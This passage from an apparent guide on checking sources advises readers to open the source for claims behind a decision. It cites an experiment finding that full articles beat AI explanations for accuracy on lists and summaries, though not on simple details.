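| Weigh a disputed conclusion | Arguments for both sides | Read the evidence behind each argument |

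None of these aids replaces opening the source for the claims that affect a decision, even if a checker has approved them.

How much of a source a reader needs to read depends on the claim. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, the type of aid made no clear difference to accuracy on simple details, such as where a study took place. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were clearly more accurate than those with an AI explanation. A short passage may be enough to confirm a location or a date, but a reader checking whether a summary gives all of a study's main findings should read the whole study.
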